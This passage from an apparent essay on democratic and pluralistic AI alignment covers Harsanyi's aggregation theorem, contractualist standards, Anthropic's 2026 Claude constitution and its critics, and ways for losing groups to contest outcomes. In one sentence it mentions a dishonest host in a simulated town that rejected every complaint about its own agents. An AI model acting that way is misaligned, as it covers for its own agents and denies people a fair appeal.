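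This would give people much more power than a survey about finished answers, but Bachmann and colleagues have not tested their framework. Most people have no views on model design, so organizations might have to represent them. Different groups may also deserve more weight at different stages. Bachmann and colleagues want a democratic body, such as a council advised by experts, to set those weights, but someone would first have to choose the council.

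### Standards that everyone could accept

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that an AI system should aim to satisfy people's combined preferences. The best-known argument for that aim is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person and the AI system follow the standard rules of rational choice under uncertainty, that they share the same beliefs, and that the system respects unanimous preferences. It must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

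U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't fix the weights, though Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people often can't rank two options, and that comparing one person's utility with another's needs a moral justification that the mathematics doesn't provide. They also think preferences are evidence of what people value rather than what ultimately matters. For example, someone may enjoy copied stories and still believe that copying stories is wrong.

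One proposal is for people to negotiate standards for each role an AI system plays, similar to the rules of the road for drivers. This is a form of *contractualism*, which holds that principles must be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody can reasonably reject. Agreement should be easier to reach because people don't have to rank all possible outcomes the same way.

If people still can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using standards that those people would hypothetically accept, or separate systems where these do little harm to others. Where the potential harm is serious, they hope people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards. But hypothetical agreement gives the real power to whoever predicts what people would accept. And in the beef case, each side could perhaps reasonably reject the other's policy. Contractualism can rule out deceiving users about beef,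 but the developer would still need a vote, a lottery or separate settings to resolve the rest.

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling give fair procedure a larger role. They argue that it isn't enough for an AI system to follow its user's intentions or to be "helpful, honest and harmless", because neither standard gives enough guidance when people's claims conflict or enough weight to the need to justify the system to those it affects. They propose aligning AI with principles that fair processes produce. This connects the vote to the reasons owed to the losers, but Baum's questions about standing, measurement and aggregation still apply because the proposal depends on the process being fair.

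### Rules written by the developer

A developer can also write the rules itself, as Anthropic did in January 2026 with a new constitution for its general-access Claude models. According to *Claude's new constitution*, the company sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and explained its reasons instead of only listing principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) aims for value judgments that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders can feel reasonably comfortable with". But when Anthropic, business customers and users disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes "get the final say".

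Askell and colleagues justify this priority by arguing that training may have given a model flawed values without anyone noticing, so people need to be able to correct it. That is a good reason for someone to have control, but it doesn't show that a company should have the final say rather than a public body. They do accept that government regulation can legitimately influence the company's decisions.

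They also offer three tests for whether a use of power is legitimate: whether the process is widely recognized as fair, whether the power is subject to meaningful checks, and whether its holders act openly. The constitution does best on openness, since anyone can read and reuse it. They count building a better product as a fair process, but customers who choose a product haven't authorized its maker to set rules for everyone it affects. The main outside checks are law, competition and criticism.

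Abiri (2026) argues in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that Anthropic's openness about its 2026 constitution doesn't give the document democratic authorization, and that its thoroughness can make questions look settled when the public should still be debating them. Abiri notes that the public constitution from Anthropic's earlier US experiment overlapped with the company's own by only about half, and that the 2026 text doesn't mention the experiment. The text also doesn't cover some specialized models. In February 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded unrestricted lawful use of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, but it based its refusal on its contract, not on the constitution.

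The point about authorization is sound, though a sample of Americans couldn't authorize rules for users in other countries either. The claim that thoroughness closes off debate is less convincing, since published reasons give critics something definite to attack. A developer's text can also protect people from a majority. Askell and colleagues list actions that Claude must never take, such as helping a group seize illegitimate and extreme power, and users can't vote these limits away. But Anthropic can revise them, so the protection depends on the company.

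### How losers can contest a result

Losers can contest a decision only if they know why they lost. Dong and colleagues require that, whenever a rule excludes an option, someone can identify the people or the better option that caused the exclusion. If 30 people blocked a policy, its supporters could ask them to explain their objection, or could propose a version that addresses it.

An appeal also needs a judge who didn't make the original decision. The dishonest host in the simulated town, for example, rejected every complaint about its own agents. Abiri suggests public bodies that would interpret an AI system's principles through concrete cases. Someone who thought a chatbot had treated them unfairly could then challenge one answer without winning a vote on the whole policy. Rights that aren't subject to a vote would give such a body grounds to overrule a majority.

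People also accept losing more easily if they sometimes win. Under majority rule, the same 60% of people can outvote the same 40% on every question. Bachmann and colleagues describe a standard of fairness over time, under which a group with 40% of the people should be able to influence at least 40% of the decisions. Their example is a chatbot that helps school students choose a degree. Leaving a university out of one answer may be reasonable, but leaving it out repeatedly is unfair if it offers suitable courses.

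One simple method adds a fraction of a point to each side's total before every decision, equal to that side's share of the people. The side with the higher total wins and then loses one point. With a 60–40 split, the majority wins the first, third and fifth decisions, and the minority wins the second and fourth. People may be tempted to hide that they like a result, because those who appear to lose gain influence over later decisions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) is part of a growing body of research on sharing repeated decisions fairly.

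Taking turns, like a lottery, makes sense only if both sides can tolerate losing. If a dangerous answer injured someone, winning the next decision wouldn't compensate them.
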